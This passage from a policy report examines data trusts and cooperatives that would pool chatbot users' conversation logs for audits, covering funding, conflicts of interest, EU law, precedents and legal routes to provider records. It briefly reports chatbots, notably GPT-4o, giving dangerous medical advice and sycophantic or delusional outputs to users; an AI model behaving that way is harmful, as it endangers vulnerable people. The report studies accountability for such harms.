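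A trustee may also protect members better than they could protect themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that many people lack the time or knowledge to review data agreements, and that harm often builds up from uses that each seemed harmless. A member who receives ten requests in a year may approve them all without reading them. A trustee's duty of care includes checking such requests, and the trustee can refuse excessive ones.

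The trustee also knows what the intermediary has released before. One auditor might hold members' ages and towns, and another their illnesses and jobs. Either file alone could be fairly safe, but someone who obtained both might identify many people. A member who approved the two requests months apart would be unlikely to notice the risk. A trustee could refuse the second request, or try to re-identify a sample of members from the combined files before deciding.

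## Funding, conflicts of interest and the record so far

An intermediary that checks every request for data needs paid staff, and whoever pays them may want something in return. Conflicts can also arise without money, because members' interests differ from each other's and from the public's.

### What an intermediary costs

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that a data intermediation service has fixed costs of about €250,000 a year. Of this, €150,000 pays for two administrators and a half-time compliance officer, and €40,000 pays for servers and security.

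A budget of €250,000 comes to €12.50 per member for an intermediary with 20,000 members, but it does not cover staff to read complaints. Hiring four reviewers at €60,000 each would raise the budget to €490,000, or €24.50 per member. If only one member in ten paid a fee, each paying member would owe €245. Clinicians, lawyers and lawsuits would cost extra.

Few people are likely to pay that much to have someone examine their chats, so an intermediary of this size would probably need outside money.

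### Members and the public

Members bear the privacy risk of an audit that mostly benefits other people. They may also dislike the outcome. Most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, so an early audit might have given OpenAI a reason to withdraw that model. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

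If an intermediary had many such users among its members, publishing its evidence could have protected vulnerable people who had never joined, but it would have risked taking away a product its own members valued. A majority of members might well have voted against publication.

### Members against each other

Suppose that, of the 40 members who complained about medication advice, Ana is suing the provider, Ben wants privacy and Carla wants payment.

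The provider offers Ana €50,000 to settle, on condition that she withdraws her transcript from the audit. Accepting may be best for her, but the other 39 could lose their strongest evidence. The intermediary cannot stop her, because members can withdraw their consent. It can avoid making the conflict worse by having a separate lawyer, not the staff who run the audit, advise her on the settlement.

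An AI developer then offers €100,000 for all 20,000 members' health conversations, or €5 each. Carla would accept. Ben's chats describe a stay in a psychiatric hospital, so he would take a much bigger risk for the same €5. As with releases to auditors, individual consent would protect him better than a vote, though the developer might pay less for a smaller collection.

### The intermediary against its members

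An intermediary short of money could be tempted to sell its members' data. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train AI on Reddit users' posts. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time, so the price was roughly 80 cents a year per daily user. At that rate, 20,000 members would bring in about $16,000 a year, a small part of the budget. Private chats might sell for more than public posts, but they would do more damage if they leaked.

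Selling conversations to the audited provider could also spoil the audit, because the provider could train its chatbot on the ones the auditor planned to replay. The chatbot would then answer those questions safely but might still give dangerous advice to someone who phrased them differently.

Dependence on one funder is a less obvious problem. If a foundation supplied €400,000 of the €490,000 budget and cared mainly about teenagers, staff would have a reason to put the medication complaints aside, even without being asked. The foundation could also change its priorities after three years and leave the intermediary with an archive it could not afford to secure.

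Support from the provider, including free services, creates the most direct conflict of interest. Replaying conversations hundreds of times costs money, so a provider might offer free use of its developer interface. Staff who rely on that access may hesitate to publish findings that could end it. An intermediary could accept access that the provider gives all qualified researchers on the same published terms, but it should pay for anything beyond that.

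### What the Data Governance Act allows

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, is meant to keep data intermediaries neutral. An organisation must notify a national authority before it offers data intermediation, and it must provide the service through a legal entity separate from its other businesses. It may not use the data for its own purposes, and it may use records of members' activity only to develop the service, which includes detecting fraud and protecting security. When it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interests.

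The Act covers data cooperatives as one kind of data intermediation service and defines them as organisations made up of individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized companies. Their main objectives must be to help members exercise their rights over data, let members discuss how others should use it, and negotiate terms before members agree. The definition does not require one vote per member. A cooperative of chatbot users that negotiated with auditors would fit it fairly well.

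These rules could restrict an intermediary that wants to analyse the logs itself. Article 12 permits extra services that make data easier to exchange, such as storing, converting or pseudonymising it, if the member requests or approves them. Removing names and putting chats in a common format should therefore be lawful. Searching 20,000 histories for dangerous advice and publishing the result looks more like using the data for the intermediary's own purposes, which the Act forbids.

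Whether the Act's rules on data intermediation apply depends on how the intermediary is set up. They cover services that aim to create commercial relationships between an open-ended number of people who have data and people who want to use it. Non-profit organisations that collect data donated for the general interest are exempt, unless they also aim to create such relationships. A charity that gathers logs for published audits could therefore probably analyse those logs, provided it complied with the GDPR and its members consented.

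A cooperative that negotiates paid access for auditors would have more trouble. To separate its negotiators from its analysts, it could set up a separate research body, which would receive the logs with members' permission and analyse them as a data user. That body would need its own accounts, insurance and management. The Commission estimates the running costs of a separate entity at about €40,000 a year for a company with 50 employees.

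### Why so few intermediaries registered

The Commission had expected a market of 100 to 150 data intermediation providers. By November 2025, only 27 had registered.

Governments were partly to blame. In May 2024 the Commission began legal proceedings against 18 member states for not telling it which authority would oversee the rules, and six still had not done so in November 2025. The definition was also open to dispute. The French authority reported that some organisations seemed to avoid the rules by claiming to serve a "closed group", which the Act exempts.

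The European Commission also describes a young market that few potential customers know about. Providers complained that they could not earn enough without selling additional services, and that the limits on enriching and analysing data hindered them. At a meeting of the European Data Innovation Board, the expert group that advises on the Act, half of the respondents called the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome. One medium-sized company put the overhead of splitting off its intermediation business at more than €1 million.

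This evidence comes largely from businesses that would benefit from looser rules. It does not show how many of the missing providers would have registered under looser rules, or how many had no customers. A lack of customers matters more for audits, since people who do not know that intermediaries exist will not join one just because it has become cheaper to run.

### Plans for a voluntary register

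The Digital Omnibus, the package that may also change access requests, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its rules on intermediaries into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary. Registered providers could use an official label and would no longer need a separate legal entity. The European Commission accepts that this could weaken oversight and users' trust, but expects little effect while the market is so small.

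The Commission's forecast of the benefits is doubtful because it starts from 150 providers, the top of its old forecast, when only 27 had registered. The Commission calculates that dropping the separate-entity requirement would cut fixed costs by 17%, and assumes that each 10% cut attracts 8% to 14% more providers. It therefore predicts 21 to 36 new providers, but applying the same percentages to the 27 registered gives about four to six.

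The 17% figure is also unreliable. The calculation adds the one-off cost of setting up a company to a year's running costs. It also divides the overhead of a 50-employee company by the fixed costs of a service with two and a half administrative and compliance staff. A small audit intermediary would probably save much less.

EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, opposes the change. EDRi's *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* warns that people may share data because they trust a label that guarantees little. It argues that a dominant platform could run an intermediary inside its own business and keep its conflicts of interest, because functional separation (different teams or units) is harder to audit than legal separation. EDRi wants only registered organisations to operate, and wants them strictly banned from using shared data for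 their own purposes. It also objects that the Commission has not established why the existing system attracted so few users.

An AI provider could open a "recognised" service for complaints about its own chatbot, and users might reasonably take the label as a sign of independence. Requiring the service to be a separate legal entity would not remove the conflict of interest, since the same parent company could own both, but outsiders could at least examine separate accounts and directors.

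Governments have moved only partly towards EDRi's position. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, keeps registration voluntary and lists conditions for the label, including fair prices, a record of the provider's activity, and a duty to act in people's best interests. A registered provider could not use the data for its own purposes. It could offer other services on request, but generally only through a functionally separate entity.

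The draft would help small audit intermediaries. It exempts micro and small enterprises, which EU law usually defines as those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, from the functional separation requirement. It also lets an intermediary provide a service at a member's request if the data is used for nothing else. Members could therefore ask the intermediary to search their logs for dangerous advice, and the same staff could do it.

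The sanctions are mild, however. A registered provider that broke the rules and did not correct the problem would lose the label and its place in the register. Members would keep their rights under the GDPR and their contract, so the contract's terms would matter more than the label.

The European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (June 2026) is much closer to EDRi's position. The table compares these proposals with the current law.

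| Text | Registration | Separation from other services | Notable addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act, in force | Compulsory notification | Separate legal entity | Best-interests duty towards individuals |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Voluntary | Functionally separate entity | Official label for registered providers |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Voluntary | Functional, with small firms exempt | Record of the provider's activity |
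| Legal Affairs draft, June 2026 | Compulsory | Legal, organisational and operational | Explicit ban on using shared data to train AI |

The committee's ban would also cover advertising, profiling and price discrimination. It would stop an intermediary from training its own model on members' chats, but not from passing chats to an outside developer on a member's instructions, so a member like Carla could still sell hers.

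The Legal Affairs Committee only advises the two committees in charge. MLex reports that their joint draft, published on 25 June, contains new rules on data intermediation. The committees presented it on 13 July and planned to negotiate amendments after the summer, according to *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026). The Council's October position may also differ from the May draft. Until the institutions agree, the Data Governance Act continues to apply.

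### What earlier trusts and cooperatives achieved

Several organisations have tried to manage data for a community, mostly in health, transport and city planning. UK Biobank shows how a charity can manage sensitive data on a large scale, though it is neither a data trust nor a data cooperative.

| Body | Date | Data | Main income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Data Institute pilots, UK | 2018–2019 | Wildlife crime, food waste, a London borough | British government | Reports and designs, but no working trust |
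| Civic data trust, Toronto | Proposed in 2018 | Sensors in a planned district | None | Dropped in 2019 |
| MIDATA, Switzerland | Founded in 2015 | Account holders' health data | Research projects | Supplied data to medical studies |
| Driver's Seat, US | Founded in 2019 | Gig drivers' trips and pay | Grants and sales of analysis | Showed drivers their real earnings |
| UK Biobank | Recruited 2006–2010 | Health data and samples from 500,000 people | Public and charitable grants, access fees | Supplies researchers worldwide |

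The British pilots tested whether organisations would share data through a trust, and had little to do with individuals pooling their own records. They also commissioned the legal report that rejected data as trust property. In 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative funded three more pilots, closer to the model that Delacroix and Lawrence had proposed. One was meant to find out whether patients who had refused to share the records held by their doctors would share them through a trust.

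Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a district in Toronto and also designed the body that would oversee the district's data. It proposed a civic data trust to approve the collection and use of data from sensors in public places. Its privacy adviser, Ann Cavoukian, resigned in October 2018 because other companies in the scheme would not have had to remove identifying details at source. Sidewalk Labs gave up the trust a year later under an agreement with Waterfront Toronto, the public agency responsible for the site. It cancelled the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty. Because the trust never operated, the case is better evidence of how hard it is for an interested company to win confidence than of how a data trust would perform.

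People could open a MIDATA account without joining the cooperative, and they decided study by study whether to share their data. The cooperative did not pay them for their data and planned to reinvest any surplus. Researchers had a reason to pay for the service because it helped them recruit patients and collect data. Auditors of chatbots might pay for similar help, but an intermediary that depended on their fees would have an incentive to approve their requests.

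Driver's Seat, a cooperative, gave its ride-hailing and delivery drivers an app they could use every day to track their hours and work out what they earned after expenses. It sold analyses of the pooled data to public agencies that wanted to understand traffic and working conditions. These buyers received findings about the group and did not need any driver's full history. An audit intermediary could sell statistics on chatbot faults to consumer groups or health services in the same way, though it would have fewer customers than sellers of traffic data do.

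UK Biobank has lasted longest, with large and varied funding, but its public purpose has not prevented disputes with the people who supply its data. In 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with insurance companies, despite saying in its early years that insurers would not get access. UK Biobank replied that its promise concerned identifiable information, and that the companies had received de-identified data for health research. A promise that lawyers and volunteers interpret differently is a poor basis for consent, so an audit intermediary should name the kinds of organisation it will always refuse.

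None of these bodies gave an auditor evidence about an AI system from its members' chats. Their history suggests that government money can start a project without securing lasting income. It also suggests that an intermediary needs either a regular buyer for its services or a funder willing to pay for a public good. Neither yet exists for chatbot complaints on any obvious scale.

### Ways to limit conflicts

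Naming audits as a purpose in the founding document can prevent some conflicts, because members could not later expect the trust or cooperative to suppress a finding to protect a popular chatbot. The purpose should be narrow, because one as broad as "beneficial research" could justify selling logs to an AI developer.

A separate audit committee would keep fundraisers away from decisions about evidence. It could include a clinician, a statistician, a privacy specialist and members chosen by lot, none of whom would raise money or negotiate with providers. MIDATA had an ethics committee to review projects, and UK Biobank uses committees to advise on ethics and access. These committees protect the people whose data researchers use. An audit committee would also have to decide which complaints deserve investigation, and there is less precedent for that.

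An endowment can protect an intermediary from a funder that changes its mind. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, gets its money through an irrevocable trust. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back after an unwelcome decision, but the Board spends the capital and depends on Meta to replace it. An audit intermediary would need an endowment of about €12 million to produce €490,000 a year indefinitely at a 4% return.

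A compulsory levy would avoid that dependence. In April 2025 Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of what they win from customers. The levy pays for research, prevention and treatment. Critics of the donations had argued that companies should not choose how much to give or to whom. A similar levy on AI providers could fund several intermediaries, with a public body distributing the money. It would need legislation, and no country appears to have adopted one for this purpose.

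Governments could also pay directly. The Council of the EU's draft would let public bodies financially support intermediaries that are legally separate from them. A government that uses the audited chatbot in its own services would also have a conflict of interest, so its grant should run for several years and leave the choice of audits to the committee. Without a levy or an endowment, an intermediary could take no more than a quarter of its income from any one funder. On a budget of €490,000, that limit would be €122,500, and losing one funder would not close the archive.

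Publishing refusals is the cheapest of these measures. NHS Digital, which managed England's health data until 2023, had an independent group that advised on requests and published its minutes, including cases where it could not recommend approval. An audit intermediary could list every request with its applicant, purpose, decision and reason. It should do the same when it decides not to investigate a group of complaints, after removing details that could identify members. The European Parliament committee's draft would require non-profits that register to collect donated data to report each year on who received access and how many people withdrew. It would not require them to list the requests they refused, although that list would give members the best evidence of whether a funder or a friendly auditor gets special treatment.

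## Bargaining power between members and providers

Even a well-funded intermediary lacks the provider's internal records, such as system prompts and safety flags. It can try to get them by bargaining on behalf of its members, because a provider may find it harder to ignore 100,000 users who ask for an audit together than one who asks alone.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes the economic case for pooling data. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and people who supply it separately get little in return. The paper calls for trusted intermediaries to negotiate with AI companies for large groups, including over the records that chatbot users generate. The terms could include payment, limits on how companies use the data, and reporting requirements.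 *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (Malchik and Feigenbaum, 2022) draws the same comparison with trade unions as Hardjono and Pentland. It describes using an online service as an implicit negotiation, which tends to favour the provider because users are scattered and mostly indifferent.

The comparison with unions is imperfect because workers on strike withhold labour that their employer does not yet have, whereas an intermediary mostly holds copies of chats that the provider already has. Refusing to share those copies does the provider no harm. To bargain, members have to threaten the provider with a loss or offer it something it lacks.

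### Forms of pressure

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for the power people gain because technology companies depend on their data. It describes three ways to use this power: data strikes, data poisoning and conscious data contribution. Members could also leave together, publicise faults or go to court.

| Form of pressure | What chatbot users would do | Main difficulty |
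|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Delete chats or stop the provider from training on new ones | The model keeps what it has already learned |
| Data poisoning | Feed the chatbot misleading conversations | It could harm other users and discredit members' evidence |
| Conscious data contribution | Give their logs to a competitor | Members give up more privacy |
| Leaving together | Move to another chatbot | Members lose a product they may like |
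| Publicity | Publish well-documented faults | Public attention fades |
| Litigation | Sue over refused requests or injuries | It is slow and expensive |

A data strike depends partly on controls that the provider designs. One user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) tried to stop a platform from training AI on private messages, and the platform asked for screenshots showing that its AI had the user's personal information. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opting out does nothing about creative works already used in training, and that opt-outs are hard to enforce while developers control them. Members who delete their chats without exporting them first also destroy their own evidence.

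Organised groups can influence a learning system by coordinating changes to their data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to this tactic. An audit intermediary should still avoid poisoning data in this way, because a provider could then dismiss any member's transcript as part of the campaign.

### How many members it takes

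The main estimates of how many people a campaign needs predate ChatGPT and concern other kinds of system. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender by deleting the strikers' ratings from two public datasets and retraining the system, then measured how well it still recommended films that people liked.

When 30% of users went on strike, the system lost about half the benefit of personalisation on the smaller dataset and 37% on the larger one. The strikers bore much of this loss because they no longer received personal recommendations. On the larger dataset, the benefit for everyone else fell by only 4%. Boycotts, in which the strikers also stopped using the service, did far more harm.

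Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated users giving their data to a small competitor. They tested two recommendation and two classification tasks. When 20% of users contributed, the competitor got at least 80% of the way to the best possible performance on every task. In some cases, 5% of users were enough to get it halfway. The first data a system receives improves it most, so a small group can help a newcomer more than it can hurt an established company.

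For a chatbot with 500 million users, 30% would be 150 million people, and even 5% would be 25 million. An intermediary with 100,000 members would represent 0.02% of users. If all its members stopped the provider from training on their chats, the provider could still learn from the other 99.98% of users.

The financial threat is equally small. Suppose 5% of users pay $20 a month. If members subscribe at the same rate, 5,000 of them pay a total of $1.2 million a year, while the provider earns $6 billion a year from all its subscribers.

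The percentages may understate how much members could help a small competitor, because the competitor benefits from the amount of data it receives, regardless of what share of another company's users supplied it. At the rate in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, 100,000 members would have about 16 million conversations. But OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. Members who joined to support audits may also not want their conversations used to train any company's chatbot, and a stronger competitor would not necessarily make the first provider open its records.

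### Leaving together

A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 shows how quickly some users will change providers. OpenAI had agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models on a classified network, after its competitor Anthropic declined a similar arrangement. The QuitGPT campaign urged people to switch to other chatbots (Euronews, 2026). According to Common Dreams, the campaign argued that ChatGPT's lead was "fragile" because OpenAI was losing market share and money.

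On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app almost four times as often as the day before, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51%, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026).

The boycott's website claimed more than 2.5 million participants, according to NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT. Here's Why*. Even if all of them left, ChatGPT would lose only about 0.4% of its 700 million weekly users. The app figures cover only a few days and do not show how many people stayed away. The campaign also concerned weapons and mass surveillance, which anger more people than auditors' lack of access to system prompts.

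Users have occasionally demanded audits. *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* reproduces a list of strikers' demands that included monthly audits and an independent investigation of data breaches. It presents the strike as an example of a tactic that fails.

Users have more success getting a product changed than getting information about it. The protests over GPT-4o led OpenAI to bring the model back, but not to disclose anything about how it worked.

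### How a provider can respond

A provider can delay by taking the full three months that the GDPR allows for complex access requests. It can invoke trade secrets, as Uber and Ola did against their drivers, or remove useful fields from its export. OpenAI dropped ChatGPT's memory entries from its export, which would hinder an audit even though nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to obstruct researchers.

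The provider could also invite members to use its own reporting channel. Twitter ran a public contest in 2021 to find biases in its image-cropping algorithm, and OpenAI held one for feedback on ChatGPT's faults. The provider controls the results of such channels, but they may help an intermediary find allies inside the company. Some of the practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed wanted user evidence because it helped them argue for fairness work at their companies.

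In two disputes, Facebook objected to researchers collecting data from volunteers, who had installed a browser extension that sent the researchers some of what Facebook showed them.

#### The NYU Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising with a browser extension called Ad Observer. Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook demanded that they stop using it and take down their results. More than 50 academic and journalistic institutions and other organisations signed a statement condemning the demand, according to NYU's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*. The digital rights group EFF thought the backlash had persuaded Facebook to back down.

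In August 2021 Facebook closed the researchers' accounts, hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* notes that Facebook took no action against the extension. But the researchers lost access to Facebook's advertising library and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking posts. In a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the researchers, Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists had lost data too.

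Facebook cited privacy as its reason. Clark (2021), a Facebook director, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and other data about people who had not installed it. Clark added that the company had offered the researchers a more comprehensive dataset on its own research platform, and that they had declined it. The researchers' side replied that the people whose data was collected were advertisers who had chosen to make their advertisements public.

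Clark also linked the decision to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later, FTC official Levine (2021) objected in a letter to Facebook, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, that the order did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. But Levine wrote that it was not the FTC's role to resolve individual disputes, so the letter did not require Facebook to restore the accounts.

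#### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, launched a similar project in March 2020 to study how Instagram ranks posts. About 1,500 volunteers took part over 14 months. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in certain ways. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied this.

In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection. Facebook also argued that the project violated the GDPR, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook spoke of "more formal engagement" if the matter was not resolved, which AlgorithmWatch took as a veiled threat to sue. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News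 Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them".

AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July and deleted its data, saying it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Facebook therefore did not have to prove that the project was unlawful.

Such disputes can also affect funding. In the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Platforms vs. PhDs*, the institute's director, Rebekah Tromble, supported legal protection for researchers who collect platform data responsibly, but said the institute could not fund scraping tools.

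#### What this means for chat logs

An intermediary that uses the provider's own export avoids most of the argument about automated collection, while one that uses a browser extension, as the Character.AI study did, is more exposed to it. Either could lose the accounts it uses to replay conversations, much as the NYU team lost its research tools. The intermediary should therefore save replay results promptly, and it should have a lawyer and an emergency fund before it publishes anything serious.

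No AI company appears to have shut down a chat-donation project in this way. In a related case, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, during its legal battle with Elon Musk in 2025. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics, while the groups saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate them. Answering a subpoena takes time and money that a small intermediary may not have.

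### Why internal records are hard to bargain for

A provider knows in advance what a payment to members will cost. Paying 100,000 members €5 each would cost €500,000 and could settle the dispute. But if the provider released records showing that it had known about dangerous medical advice for months, 1,000 injured users might each sue for €50,000, or €50 million in total. Its lawyers would probably advise against disclosure even if the records were likely to be harmless.

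Non-members would also get most of the benefit of disclosure. Members who leave in protest bear the disadvantages themselves, so each has a reason to let others do it. Organising members would be easier if the goal were better terms for them alone, such as a discount.

Another obstacle is a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described, which Vincent, Prewitt and Li discuss as a general weakness of information markets. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. If an intermediary shows a provider its evidence of a fault, the provider may fix the fault and offer nothing in return. Users would be safer, but the auditor would still not know the cause. The intermediary must not offer to keep the fault secret in exchange for records or money, because that would betray other users and could amount to blackmail.

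### When a small group has influence

Pooling still lets members share the cost of a lawyer and a negotiator who knows what other providers have agreed to. Members can also offer to tell the provider what happened after a chat. A provider that wants to improve its medical answers might exchange some records for interviews with the 40 complainants, if they agreed.

Members have more power when they make up a large share of a particular market. In the 2019 simulations, when half of the users under 18 went on strike, recommendations for the other under-18s worsened nine times as much as those for everyone else. If a specialised medical chatbot has 10,000 users and 3,000 are nurses in one union, the union represents 30% of the market.

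Workers can also withhold their labour. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) contrasts tactics based on data, such as fan-fiction writers removing their stories from public view, with collective action at work, such as the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The studios could not easily replace the screenwriters' work, so the writers won a contract that requires studios to tell them when material they are given was generated by AI.

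Large business customers have a different advantage because they negotiate contracts. A hospital group that pays $30 a month for each of 50,000 staff is worth $18 million a year to the provider, 15 times as much as the 100,000 members in the earlier example. The group could refuse to renew unless the provider gives an outside auditor access. An intermediary could help by showing the group which faults patients and staff have reported and drafting the audit clause.

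A finding can also matter because it interests a regulator. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general demanded that AI companies protect users from "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. They also asked for independent audits. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states in June 2026. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) described demands for internal documents on consumer data and the safety of minors. Officials investigating such harms could use transcripts like those the Human Line Project collected. A provider may cooperate with an intermediary earlier if it expects officials to see the same evidence.

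An intermediary without any of these advantages should start with requests the provider can easily grant. It could ask the provider to confirm the times and model versions of the 40 conversations, publish the share of users on each version, and give notice before removing anything from its export. In return, the intermediary could tell the provider about each fault some weeks before publication, as security researchers commonly do, unless the delay would endanger users.

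## Compelled access and the role left for a users' intermediary

When bargaining fails, the law can sometimes force a provider to open its records, but mostly at the demand of regulators, academic researchers and opponents in lawsuits. A data trust or cooperative can rarely demand the records itself, though it can often help somebody who can.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can get | Position of a trust or cooperative |
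|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Internal data on systemic risks | Qualifies only if research is its main purpose |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Data already public on the service | A non-profit could qualify |
| AI Act, powers over models | The European Commission | Documents, information and access to the model | Can supply evidence |
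| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | A regulator's attention, but no records | Qualifies |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer | What the auditor needs to check compliance | Can supply evidence |
| Lawsuits | The parties | Records relevant to the dispute | Must be a party or help a member who sues |

### Researcher access in Europe

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets vetted researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The data must be used to study systemic risks, which include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission's detailed rules give the results of product trials as an example of such data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to decide whether to require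 the provider to share the data. The provider can ask the regulator to amend the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's extra duties apply from January 2027, so researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to obtain its records. The Commission does not appear to have designated any other stand-alone chatbot.

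It is unclear how many of ChatGPT's conversations the rules will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, while many chats involve no web search. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Until somebody settles this, a researcher studying the 40 complaints about medication would have a stronger claim to the conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web than to the others.

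Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A charitable trust set up mainly for research could try to qualify, but a cooperative that exists to serve its members would find it harder. AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin non-profit that deleted its Instagram data in 2021 for fear of a lawsuit, is an encouraging precedent. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that it now has vetted access, which it is using to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

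An intermediary that does not qualify could work with a university. The university would request the provider's records, and the intermediary would supply members' accounts of what happened after the chats. Article 40(12) is open to more applicants but less useful for auditing chatbots, because it covers only publicly accessible data and most chats are private.

Enforcement can be slow. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access to public data, and fined it €120 million two years later.

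### Inspection and complaints under the AI Act

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office can demand documents and other information from a developer, evaluate a model through the developer interface or the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

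These are the strongest powers in Europe for finding out why a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but outsiders cannot make the Commission use them. The Act also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, so the records might never reach an auditor who works with members.

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI products, if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. A trust or cooperative can complain in its own name. When one company makes both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office has the powers of that authority. The Office must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to see any records.

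Bad medical advice does not by itself violate the AI Act, so the intermediary would have to connect its 40 complaints to a particular duty under the Act. One such duty requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

### Audits required by American states

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must hire its own auditor each year (DLA Piper, 2026). According to a fact sheet by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

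The audits will check whether developers comply with the law's requirements on safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they manage catastrophic risks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois, New York and California laws focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Forty people each receiving dangerous advice about a medicine would not meet that threshold.

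State attorneys general enforce these laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits, while California's lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties but does not expressly bar private suits. An intermediary could still send an auditor relevant evidence, such as a log of a chatbot helping to plan a cyberattack, but the auditor would not have to use it.

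### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

The largest known disclosure of chatbot logs came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in a federal court in New York, and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed a method that would have involved more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They chose the conversations themselves from a list of metadata, such as dates.

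In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered it to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant and that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

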